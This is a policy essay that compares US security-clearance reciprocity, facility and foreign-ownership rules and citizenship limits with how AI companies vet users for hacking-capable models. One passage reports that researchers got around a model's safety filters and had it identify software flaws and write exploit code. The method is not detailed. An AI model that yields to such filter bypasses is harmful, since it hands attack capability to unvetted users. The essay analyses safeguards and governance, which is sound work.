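In a January 2024 review, GAO surveyed 31 agencies about reciprocity. Twenty-eight said the databases sometimes lacked information they needed, and 22 called incomplete or inaccurate records their biggest obstacle. The government keeps these records in three main systems. Staff can open one of them, the intelligence agencies' Scattered Castles, only from a specially secured room, and two of the surveyed agencies had no access to it. Six said intelligence agencies don't enter polygraph information there. If an agency can't see that a recruit passed a polygraph last year, it will probably ask for another.

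Seventeen agencies also said that doubts about other agencies' vetting at times affected their reciprocity decisions, although 12 of them said this happened rarely. One agency objected that some others grant access to compartmented intelligence without requiring a clean polygraph result. ODNI officials told GAO that some agencies reinvestigate people or judge them again before accepting a clearance, which SEAD 7 forbids. INSA, an association whose members include intelligence contractors, reports that some agencies judge the same investigation twice to the same standard, first for Top Secret access and then for compartmented information. It complains that SEAD 7 leaves agencies too much room for interpretation.

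The survey suggests that missing records cause more trouble than distrust does. But the 31 agencies were not a representative sample, and officials may find it easier to blame missing records than to admit that they don't trust their colleagues.

Thirty of the 31 agencies said they sometimes contacted other agencies when trying to accept a clearance, but according to GAO, ODNI holds that reciprocity decisions don't require this communication.

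Nobody knows how often agencies refuse reciprocity, because the figures ODNI collects are unreliable. Two of the five agencies whose data GAO examined, including DCSA, had not reported their refusals. Of 109 contractors, 66 were satisfied with the process. The main complaint was poor communication. Of the 48 contractors who answered a question about delays, 40 said agencies rarely or never told them what was happening.

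### Transfer of Trust

Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, officials call a move to a new organisation at the same or a lower level a "Transfer of Trust". The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA took up to two days to authorise such moves within the Defense Department in spring 2026. That is fast, but moves within one department should be the easiest. The council does not yet have a figure for the whole government.

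Moving people between departments faster depends on a shared store of unclassified vetting records called the Low Side Repository. It was due to support Transfer of Trust by June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council then reported that DCSA expected to close the remaining gaps by September and spend the rest of the year fixing problems. Talks with agencies about what they needed from the repository had fallen behind schedule earlier in the year. In July, GAO still listed better records for reciprocity among its priority recommendations to ODNI.

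Even a complete repository would leave a gap, because ODNI officials told GAO that intelligence agencies did not plan to use NBIS, the system it belongs to. DCSA wants each person to eventually have a single vetting record. DefenseScoop reports that the government now expects to finish the wider reform at the end of fiscal 2028.

Many jobs require both a clearance and a finding that the person is suitable for federal employment. An older database can't record both at once, so agencies tended to enter only the clearance, and the next employer had to track down the suitability decision. In September 2025 the Office of Personnel Management addressed this without a new computer system by issuing guidance that lets the new employer rely on the recorded clearance when it judges suitability.

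### One approval, one provider

AI companies already let customers use one approval in some other companies' products. An organisation applies once to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and can then extend the approval to Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and to some outside coding tools. On Google Cloud, for example, the customer runs a command to link a project to its Anthropic account, then switches on its approved tier. However, Specialized Access doesn't work through outside coding tools, and one of Amazon's services is open only to certain customers because it doesn't yet support human review of flagged activity.

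These arrangements resemble a cleared employee's move within one government department, because Anthropic makes every decision and can withdraw it. Its application instructions don't mention approval by another AI company as evidence. It is unclear whether any two providers recognise each other's decisions.

AI providers would have some reason to hesitate before accepting each other's approvals. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI may weigh those risks differently, so its approval of a firm for Daybreak Red wouldn't settle whether Anthropic should grant Red Team Access.

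### How a portable credential would work

Providers could share facts about a person without sharing the final decision. Suppose a penetration tester at a four-person firm wants to use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and both companies accept credentials issued by an industry body.

1. The issuer compares the tester's passport with a live video of her face. It phones her firm on a number it has found itself, and confirms her testing certificate with the organisation that awarded it.
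2. The issuer records each fact as a separate entry, adds an expiry date and signs the set with a secret digital key. It also ties the credential to a small hardware device that the tester keeps.
3. The tester applies to OpenAI and reveals only three entries: that the issuer has verified her identity, that she works for the firm, and that she holds the certificate. Her passport number, date of birth and home address stay hidden.
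4. OpenAI checks the signature with a matching key that the issuer has published. The check fails if anyone has altered an entry. OpenAI also sends a random number for her device to sign, so a thief can't use a copy of the credential without the device.
5. OpenAI looks up the credential on the issuer's list of revoked ones and, if it isn't there, accepts the three facts.

The issuer can hide entries by signing a scrambled version of each one, called a hash. When the tester reveals an entry, OpenAI hashes it the same way and checks the result against the signed hash. The issuer mixes a random value into each entry before hashing it, because otherwise a provider could work out the tester's date of birth by hashing every possible date.

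When she applies to Anthropic, only the last three steps need repeating, and software can do them in seconds. Each provider still has to ask what she plans to do, whether her clients have agreed and whether her firm qualifies. The credential therefore serves some of the functions of a clearance, but each provider still decides on access.

Suppose she leaves the firm six months later. The firm tells the issuer, which revokes her credential and can issue a new one that omits her employer. If both providers check the issuer's revocation list daily, she loses the firm's access to both within a day. Without the credential, an administrator would have to remember to end her access at each provider. The providers should download the whole list, because asking about her by name would show the issuer which models she uses.

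### What users and providers would gain

If four testers applied separately to five providers, they could need 20 identity checks. A shared credential would reduce that to four, and one issuer instead of five companies would hold the passport scans. Small firms would benefit most, since they have no staff to handle applications. A tester whose usual model refused a task or went offline could also switch to another without waiting two weeks for approval.

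Providers could use the credential to recognise someone they had banned, as long as that person couldn't get a second one under a new name. To prevent people from getting a second credential, the issuer would have to keep identifying information, such as a passport number or a facial scan, long after revoking the first, which would reduce the privacy benefit.

### When the issuer makes a mistake

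The arithmetic for a shared credential is more favourable than critics suggest when they object that one mistaken approval would give access to every provider. The illustrative screen from earlier catches 70% of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The table compares five providers that each run this screen independently with five that rely on one issuer to run it once.

| Outcome for one applicant | Five separate screens | One shared credential |
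| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker gets into at least one provider | 83% | 30% |
| Attacker gets into all five | 0.2% | 30% |
| Honest person refused by at least one provider | 10% | 2% |
| Honest person refused by all five | Almost never | 2% |

An attacker who needs only one hacking model is more likely to succeed against separate screens, which give five chances to get through (1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%). The shared credential protects less well against an attacker who wants several accounts, for example to split a job so that no provider sees all of it. In practice the figures in the two columns would be closer, since a forged passport that fools one provider may well fool the rest.

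The more serious risk is to honest applicants. When providers screen separately, almost all of them are accepted by at least one provider, but with a shared credential, 2% lose access to every provider at once. One safeguard would be for a person to review every refusal before it takes effect, and for someone else to hear any appeal. This would be better than letting people without a credential apply directly to providers, because attackers could use that route too.

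A stolen credential would also be more useful to a thief if it worked at five companies, and the tester's hardware device would have the same weaknesses as the security keys OpenAI already requires. The worst theft would be of the issuer's signing key, because the thief could then create convincing credentials for people who don't exist. Providers would have to stop accepting that key immediately, which would lock out honest users until the issuer replaced their credentials.

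### Sharing bans

Suppose OpenAI bans the tester because her account attacked a server outside the agreed scope, but the client later turns out to have supplied the wrong address. If a shared list gave only "banned for misuse" as the reason, Anthropic would probably ban her as well. A useful report would include what happened, OpenAI's evidence and whether she disputes it. OpenAI would also have to correct the report promptly, and every provider that had received it would need the correction.

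A body that circulates such reports takes on legal risk. US credit-reporting law covers more than loans and might apply to the body, which would then have to keep its reports accurate and investigate disputes. A tester who lost work over a false report might also sue the body for defamation.

Competition law is a further problem, because rival AI companies that agree not to serve someone can face a claim that they organised a boycott. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private phone lines to two Texas brokerage firms without telling the firms why. The lack of notice and a hearing was central to the ruling. AI companies would face less legal risk if they shared evidence, told the person about it, and each decided independently what to do. An automatic ban across all providers would need much stronger legal justification.

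### What reciprocity needs

Providers would first need common standards for the facts they share. "Identity verified" might mean a live video check at one company and an emailed photo at another, so the credential should list which checks the issuer made and when. Agreeing on common standards for deciding whom to trust would be much harder. Government agencies already share adjudicative guidelines, but more than half of the agencies GAO surveyed still had doubts about each other's vetting.

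They would also need a shared record that is complete and current. An issuer that learned of a job change two months late would repeat the government's main failure with reciprocity, and providers would soon go back to vetting users themselves.

The third condition is liability for errors, which Security Executive Agent Directive 7 lacks. The directive gives people no right to enforce it, and it doesn't make an agency pay when another agency relies on its mistake. An official who accepts someone else's bad decision may be blamed for it, so repeating the work can be safer for the official even when it wastes public money.

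An AI credential could do better through contracts in which the issuer agrees to compensate providers if it skips a promised check, and users if it fails to correct a false report. An issuer could not realistically cover all the damage from a ransomware attack, and none would accept that risk for the price of an identity check. Providers should therefore start by sharing identity, employment and professional certificates, which are fairly easy to verify, and keep deciding for themselves who gets access to the most dangerous tiers.

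## Clearing companies: facility clearances and foreign ownership

An AI company may know which firm a tester works for without knowing who controls that firm. The US government clears companies separately from their staff for this reason. A company needs a facility clearance before any of its employees can see classified information for its contracts, and officials examine its owners, managers and security arrangements before granting one. The ownership rules that AI companies apply are much simpler, and a firm can satisfy them even if it has a foreign investor that would worry the government.

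### How a company gets a clearance

Suppose an American firm of 40 penetration testers wants to test a classified Navy network. It can't apply for a facility clearance itself. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rules for cleared contractors, requires a government agency or a cleared company to sponsor the firm for particular work that needs access to classified information. The firm must also be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business.

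The firm must fill three posts with people cleared to the same level as the firm itself, though one person can hold more than one post. A senior manager is accountable for the operation and can't delegate that responsibility. A facility security officer supervises the security measures, and a third official runs an insider threat programme, which gathers signs that an employee may be a danger. The government also looks at anyone else who owns a majority of the firm or can influence its decisions. Those people must either get clearances too or be excluded from classified information by a formal board resolution.

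The firm fills in Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about its foreign interests, and submits a new one when its answers change significantly. When it starts talks about selling itself to a foreign buyer, it has to notify the government and propose a way to limit the buyer's influence.

A cleared firm must inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior manager certifies the results in writing. Government inspectors also inspect it, usually with notice but sometimes without. The firm must also report any sign that a subcontractor can't protect classified information.

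OpenAI has taken a small step in the same direction by reserving Daybreak Red mainly for businesses. This gives OpenAI an organisation to hold responsible if a user misbehaves, although the business still chooses the users.

### Remedies for foreign ownership

A company with a foreign owner can still be cleared, since US policy allows foreign investment that is consistent with national security. Officials treat a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. They consider the size of the stake, the sensitivity of the information, any ownership by a foreign government, and the record of espionage against American targets, among other factors. A foreign stake as small as 5% can require remedies, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication.

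The table lists the main remedies, from the mildest to the strictest. The examples come from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | The foreign owner can't appoint a director, such as a British investor with 10% of the votes | The board names the owner and certifies each year that the owner has no access to secrets |
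| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, such as a Danish corporation with 25% | At least one cleared American with no ties to the owner joins the board |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority, and independent directors help oversee classified work |
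| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner hands its voting rights to cleared Americans |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner hands over legal title to its shares as well as the votes |

Under a special security agreement, a foreign majority owner takes part in running the company, but the government may have to make a separate finding before the company can see Top Secret and other especially sensitive material. A proxy agreement or voting trust removes that restriction, but the owner gives up almost everything except the profits and a say in major events such as a merger, the sale of the company's assets or a bankruptcy filing.

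All the remedies except a board resolution require a permanent security committee of the board, an annual meeting with the government and an annual compliance report. Officials can also make the company separate its networks from its foreign owner's, and they generally don't let the company and the owner share an address.

A company can come under foreign influence through shares, but also by owing money to a foreign lender or earning most of its income from one foreign customer. Officials can ask the company to end the loan, find other customers or move classified work into a separate part of the business. A company that can't or won't agree to an acceptable remedy loses the use of its clearance.

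### Too few inspectors

These arrangements depend on DCSA checking that companies follow them, but it doesn't have enough staff to do so on schedule. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA completed only 4,634 in fiscal 2025. At that rate, each facility would get a review about every two years and eight months. According to GAO, DCSA conducts less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to.

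DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. In September 2025, contractors had 1,032 known vulnerabilities still to fix. DCSA handled 815 security violations during the fiscal year, most of which contractors had reported themselves. Many involved classified information found on an unclassified computer system. Companies do report accidents, but a company that was letting a foreign owner see classified information would have a strong reason not to report it.

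DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal 2025 and spent $163.2 million on it, or about $13,000 per facility. From 2021 to 2023 it spent little more than $100 million a year, compared with at least $1.2 billion a year on vetting people. In 2023 DCSA proposed several ways to expand its oversight, the largest of which would have added 436 staff. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of them, and its officials said the proposal lacked data and a clear link to policy requirements.

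Remote inspection hasn't solved the problem. A national centre with 11 civil servants and 47 contractors remotely oversees about 5,000 facilities that keep no classified material on site. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and participants in every one criticised the centre. In eight groups, staff said in-person visits were critical for finding breaches. One participant described asking a five-person company about its insider threat programme and being told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it".

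Ownership records can also fall out of date. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve a reported change, such as new ownership, and that companies can submit only one change at a time. GAO made four recommendations, including one for a plan to address the staff shortage, and the Defense Department agreed with all of them.

### Ownership rules at Anthropic

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in those places. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried that these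 companies could use Claude to help train competing models.

A later update led Russian media to report in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found the company's list of supported countries unchanged from the May version. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, describes most of its changes as clarifications. The rules bar customers that are majority-owned or otherwise controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

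The 50% line is therefore only one part of the test, because a smaller owner can also have control. Anthropic's announcements don't explain how it decides who controls a company when nobody has a majority. A company that wants to comply can check its share register, but it may have to guess whether an investor's other rights amount to control.

### Screening resellers

An AI company can't apply an ownership rule to customers it doesn't know about. Model routers, also called AI gateways, buy access to models and pass it on to their own customers. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required these businesses to get its approval before offering direct access to its models. A company doesn't need approval merely for building a model into its own app, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

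Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, says approved resellers must maintain safeguards that match OpenAI's, investigate possible violations and coordinate enforcement, so that a user banned by one reseller can't move to another. Huxiu expects these requirements to cause trouble for b.ai, a reseller that has more than two million users and offers anonymous payment. A reseller can't properly investigate customers it doesn't know, so b.ai would have to change its business or stop offering OpenAI's models.

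OpenAI also has a commercial reason to screen resellers. Huxiu reports that some of them draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge as little as 5% of OpenAI's official price. In one audit, such services failed 46% of tests that checked whether they supplied the model they advertised. The rule can protect OpenAI's income, and it can also improve security because an account shared by hundreds of strangers is of little use for tracing an attack.

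The government clears each subcontractor that needs access to classified information, and requires the main contractor to have a clearance at least as high as the subcontractor's. OpenAI is less strict and relies on approved resellers to police their own customers, which is cheaper but gives it less information about who is using its models.

### A firm with a 30% Chinese owner

Suppose a Chinese fund owns 30% of the 40-person testing firm and appoints one of its five directors. The American founders own the rest and appoint the other four.

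The firm passes Anthropic's 50% test. It probably passes the wider test of control too, since the founders can outvote the fund. It could fail if the fund had a veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive. It would almost certainly fail if a second Chinese investor bought 25%, because Anthropic's wording suggests that the company would add the two stakes together, for a total of 55%.

Other American rules define control more broadly. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, which applies to government reviews of foreign investment, an owner can have control through board representation, a contract or a "dominant minority" of the votes, even if it has never used that power. The fund's 30% wouldn't be dominant here, but it might be if hundreds of small shareholders owned the rest.

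For a facility clearance, the fund's stake would lead to a FOCI review even without a veto. A board resolution would not be enough, because the fund has a director on the firm's board. The firm's ownership is close to DCSA's example of a Danish corporation with a 25% stake and a board seat, which suggests the firm would need a security control agreement. It would appoint an independent American director, set up a security committee and write a plan to keep its foreign director and any foreign visitors away from classified work. The firm could then work at any classification level for which it was otherwise eligible.

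Officials would probably be more wary of a Chinese fund than of a Danish corporation. They would want to know whether the Chinese government owned part of the fund, and they would consider China's record of spying on American companies. They could demand stronger measures or refuse the clearance. The founders might find it quicker to buy out the fund.

The same firm could therefore be an ordinary customer for Claude and a difficult case for a clearance. That difference is reasonable for general office work but harder to defend for exploit development, because a director who sees the firm's reports could learn about unpatched flaws in its clients' systems. Anthropic's reviewers already consider whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, so they may ask about the fund before approving Red Team Access. If the answer worried them, they would have no published remedy to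 offer.

### What remedies could look like

Anthropic could approve the firm on conditions adapted from the government's. The firm's board would pass a resolution barring the fund's director from the firm's Claude accounts, logs and test reports. Only named testers who don't answer to that director could use the special access. The firm would keep the model's output on systems the fund can't reach, and would tell Anthropic before its ownership changes. Once a year, the chief executive would sign a statement that the firm had followed these rules.

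Anthropic could check some of this from its records, such as which users log in and what they ask for, but it couldn't see a tester emailing a report to the fund's director. DCSA has the same difficulty, which is one reason it requires independent directors who can watch from inside the company. A small testing firm may not be able to afford an independent director, but it could name an outside lawyer or accountant to whom staff can report pressure from the fund.

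These remedies would work much better for minority owners than for majority owners. A majority owner can usually replace the managers, so employees would take a serious risk by reporting interference. The government solves this with proxy agreements and voting trusts, but few owners would give up their votes to get a better hacking tool. Anthropic is therefore sensible to refuse majority-owned companies outright, and remedies would be most useful for stakes of roughly 5% to 50%.

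For a single urgent job, Anthropic could also copy the government's limited clearance, which covers one contract for a company that has no FOCI remedy in place. Approval would end with the job, and the company would have to apply again for the next one.

### Who would check

Anthropic's own staff could inspect these firms, but they would need a contractual right to interview employees and look at internal records. They would also be inspecting their employer's customers, so they should not report to the sales team. Outside auditors would be more independent as long as Anthropic chose and paid them, because an auditor paid by the customer could lose business by finding problems. The auditors' pay should not depend on how quickly they finish, as it did at USIS.

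The cost looks manageable if few firms need remedies. At DCSA's average of about $13,000 per facility, overseeing 100 firms would cost $1.3 million a year. Small firms with no classified documents or secure rooms might cost less to oversee, but sending inspectors abroad could easily cost more.

The government already reviews applications for Specialized Access, but it is poorly placed to vet other companies because it can't complete its existing inspections. A firm that already has a FOCI agreement could still offer it as evidence that the firm can limit a foreign owner's influence. Anthropic should ask when DCSA last visited the firm. The agreement protects classified information and may not cover exploits the firm writes with Claude.

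If Anthropic doesn't want to pay for inspections, it could keep a yes-or-no rule and make it stricter for dangerous tools. It could refuse Red Team Access to any firm in which an investor from an unsupported region has a board seat or a veto, while keeping the 50% threshold for ordinary use. The testing firm would lose the access it most needs, even if the fund had never interfered. But its founders would know what they had to change.

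## Citizenship rules and a global research community

The US government does not give security clearances to foreign citizens, though it can clear a company with a foreign owner. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied a similar rule to AI by barring foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. A citizenship test would be a poor way to choose who may use a hacking model, because it would turn away far more defenders than attackers.

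### The rule and its exceptions

*Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) limits eligibility to citizens whose history shows loyalty to the United States and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". One reason for the citizenship rule is that a foreign state can put pressure on its own citizens, for example by threatening relatives at home. Foreigners' backgrounds can also be hard to check, and the order allows them limited access only if investigators can check the previous ten years of their lives.

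Citizenship is a rough guide to how much of an applicant's past can be checked and to whether they are loyal. An American who grew up abroad may have fewer records in the United States than a foreigner who came as a student 15 years ago. Britain generally gives more weight to how long an applicant has lived in the country, and reserves only some posts for its own nationals. Herbig's cases of American spies show that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty, although a study of Americans can't show whether foreigners would have been less loyal.

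Suppose a Navy contractor needs a Canadian cryptographer. She can't have a clearance, but she may qualify for the Limited Access Authorization described in DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The contractor first needs either an export licence or an official decision that the government may disclose the information to her. The senior official responsible for the contract endorses the request, and the contractor submits a plan for controlling what she can reach. She then goes through the investigation used for Top Secret, which costs thirteen times as much as a citizen's Secret investigation, although her access can be no higher than Secret.

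A Canadian's access covers one project and ends with it. Under the executive order, she can't see anything more sensitive than the government would release to Canada. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) allows non-citizens access only in rare cases, when the work urgently needs an unusual skill and no suitable citizen is available. It also rules out interim access. A companion checklist, from STIG Viewer (2026), requires a cleared American to keep continuous control of the places where classified material is stored, and limits the non-citizen's computer access to what she is authorised to see.

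If she becomes an American citizen, she can apply for a clearance at any level, even if she remains a Canadian citizen too. Under the 2005 guidelines, using any right of foreign citizenship after becoming an American was disqualifying, and ClearanceJobs (2017) reports that applicants who refused to give up a foreign passport could not mitigate this, even if the country was friendly. The current guidelines dropped that rule. According to Tully Legal's *Security Clearance Issues for Dual Citizens*, dual citizens can keep their foreign passports and may read material marked as closed to foreigners. Adjudicators still consider their foreign ties.

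### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had heavy filters for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's filters. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

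On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. Under the export regulations, that term excludes permanent residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* An Indian engineer with a green card could therefore have kept her access to Fable, even though she couldn't get a security clearance, but a colleague on a work visa could not have. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

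The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Ordinary identity checks would not have solved this, since a driving licence usually doesn't show the holder's citizenship.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. It cited a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns about Fable, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading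 the model. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic objected that the Amazon technique had revealed nothing special. When it tested other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risk that other public models didn't already pose, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

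More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They argued that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

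On the published evidence, the experts were right about this technique. The government had good reason to worry about foreign spies using a model this capable, and it may have had unpublished evidence. But a nationality rule was an odd way to address a weak filter, because the technique would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service could have used an American's account.

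On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", which were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers. Within two weeks, officials had switched from screening users by nationality to screening them by employer.

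Fable stayed offline for several more days, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a small group of known users more than they trusted a filter. A clearance system also relies on trust in known people.

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report serious bypasses quickly. None of its published commitments involved checking users' nationality.

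The government could issue a similar order again. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In August, five senators asked the administration whether it would again use export law to restrict foreigners inside the United States, and how it would avoid cutting off allies and foreign employees who pose no risk (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

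### What a citizenship rule would cost

American AI companies depend heavily on people from other countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that, in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That includes naturalised citizens and some Americans who went to foreign universities, so a citizenship rule would exclude less than 70% of them. AI researchers are a different group from the people who hunt for software flaws, but flaw hunting is at least as easy to do from abroad, because anyone with a computer can study open-source code or enter most bug bounty programmes.

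Defenders outside the United States were already using Mythos-class models or were about to. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. A copy of Anthropic's website in Hacker News' *Fable 5 is gone from model lists* shows that on 2 June the company announced it was extending access to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations, its international partners had to keep waiting.

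In the earlier example, 50 of the 50,000 applicants were malicious. Suppose half the applicants are foreign and, as the best case for a citizenship rule, all 50 attackers are among them. The rule would stop every attacker but refuse 24,950 honest people, or 499 for each attacker. The company's ordinary checks refused about 29 honest people for each attacker they stopped. Adding the rule to those checks would stop the remaining 15 attackers and refuse another 24,451 honest applicants, or about 1,630 for each attacker. In reality the rule would stop fewer attackers, because some would be American and others would forge or borrow an American identity.

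Some people who were refused access would turn to other models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order showed allies they could lose a leading model overnight, strengthening the case for building their own or relying on open-weight ones. The senators pointed out that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order. One share price is weak evidence of where customers went, but the concern is reasonable.

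### Substitutes for a passport test

An AI company could sort applicants by country of citizenship. Export law already does this to some extent by letting citizens of partner countries receive certain controlled technology without a licence. Chinese citizens have no comparable exception, although China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. Such a system costs little to run, but a passport doesn't show where someone lives or who can pressure them. A Chinese citizen who has spent 20 years in Berlin may be less exposed to the Chinese government than a German who works in Shanghai.

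American arms export rules contain a more careful test. According to Just Security, they allow certain transfers if the employee has a clearance from the host government, or if the employer screens for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern. These include regular travel there, business ties, and continuing contact with their agents or citizens. An AI company could usefully ask whether an applicant works for a foreign government or takes money from one, but it should leave out ordinary family contact, as with Guideline B.

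Allied governments could do some of the vetting. When a foreigner at an American contractor needs NATO secrets for a particular contract, DCSA accepts a clearance from the person's own government if that government confirms it through official channels. The US government could ask for the same confirmation for foreign members of a team applying for Anthropic's Specialized Access, since it already reviews those applications. This would not help most independent researchers, who have no clearance to confirm. A clearance also doesn't guarantee that someone is trustworthy, since Peter Williams had presumably passed Australian vetting.

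Sponsorship by a known employer would help many more people. Under the second June letter, a foreign engineer at an approved power company regained access through her employer. Freelancers would need another sponsor, such as a bug bounty platform that has paid them for several years or a foundation that maintains the software they work on. A public credit for finding a flaw is as easy to check for someone in Nigeria as for someone in Ohio, and Anthropic already accepts such credits from testing firms.

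If nobody can vouch for applicants and an AI company can't check their records, it can offer them limited access and monitor their use more closely. The Canadian cryptographer's authorisation relies on the same idea. The company could keep full logs for these users, require them to name their targets in advance, or run their tests on machines it controls. Users could still copy an exploit and misuse it elsewhere, so the most dangerous tools should also require a sponsor.

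For most applicants, sponsorship and monitoring would address the government's concerns better than a list of countries. If a company treats some countries differently, it should publish a list of those countries. With a published list, the five researchers outside the United States and Europe who lost Daybreak access in August would have known whether their location counted against them.

### Refusing customers by nationality

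An American company that turned foreigners away on its own initiative could face a discrimination claim. Section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, a civil rights law from just after the Civil War, gives everyone within the country's jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It forbids private businesses to discriminate by race, but courts have disagreed about whether it also forbids them to refuse people because they aren't US citizens.

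In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for a bank that had refused an Indian citizen a credit card partly because he was not an American. In 1991, Congress amended the civil rights law at issue to cover private discrimination explicitly. In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York held that the amended law protects foreigners from discrimination by private businesses.

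Refusing people from particular countries also carries legal risk. Section 1981 covers ancestry and ethnicity but not country of origin alone, and origin is hard to separate from ethnicity. A company that rejected everyone born in Iran would risk a claim that it was rejecting Iranians as an ethnic group. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also expressly bars businesses from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status. These laws mainly protect people inside the country or the state, so a company takes less legal risk by refusing a Nigerian in Lagos than a Nigerian in San Francisco.

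If the government validly requires a licence before foreigners can access a model, the company must refuse them until it has one, even if refusing them would otherwise be risky. But the June order may not have been valid. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's code or parameters.

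The government's best reply is that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. According to the essay, this reply would probably fail because the same regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though an expert could reverse-engineer its source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

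Even without such an order, a model's answer can count as controlled technology. Just Security notes that this could happen when staff test the model on weapons or hacking, and that a company can't always predict which answers will qualify. An AI company may therefore need to know some users' nationality, but it could ask only when a request approaches controlled material rather than on the general application.

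## What the law lets a private company check

An AI company may have no lawful way to find out what it wants to know about an applicant. American law lets it buy a credit report or a commercial criminal record check if the applicant clearly agrees. It can't search the FBI's files, and in the European Union it often can't record a criminal conviction. Government investigators can check much more because Congress has authorized them to and applicants sign broad releases.

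### What investigators can open

The U.S. Code's *Access to criminal history records for national security and other purposes* requires police forces and courts to give clearance investigators all the criminal records they hold on an applicant, whatever state law says. If a Nevada court sealed the file on an applicant's old fraud charge, investigators can still get it if Nevada's police can see it for background checks. Only certain federal agencies, such as the Defense Department and the CIA, and the contractors that investigate for them can demand these records, and they need the applicant's written consent.

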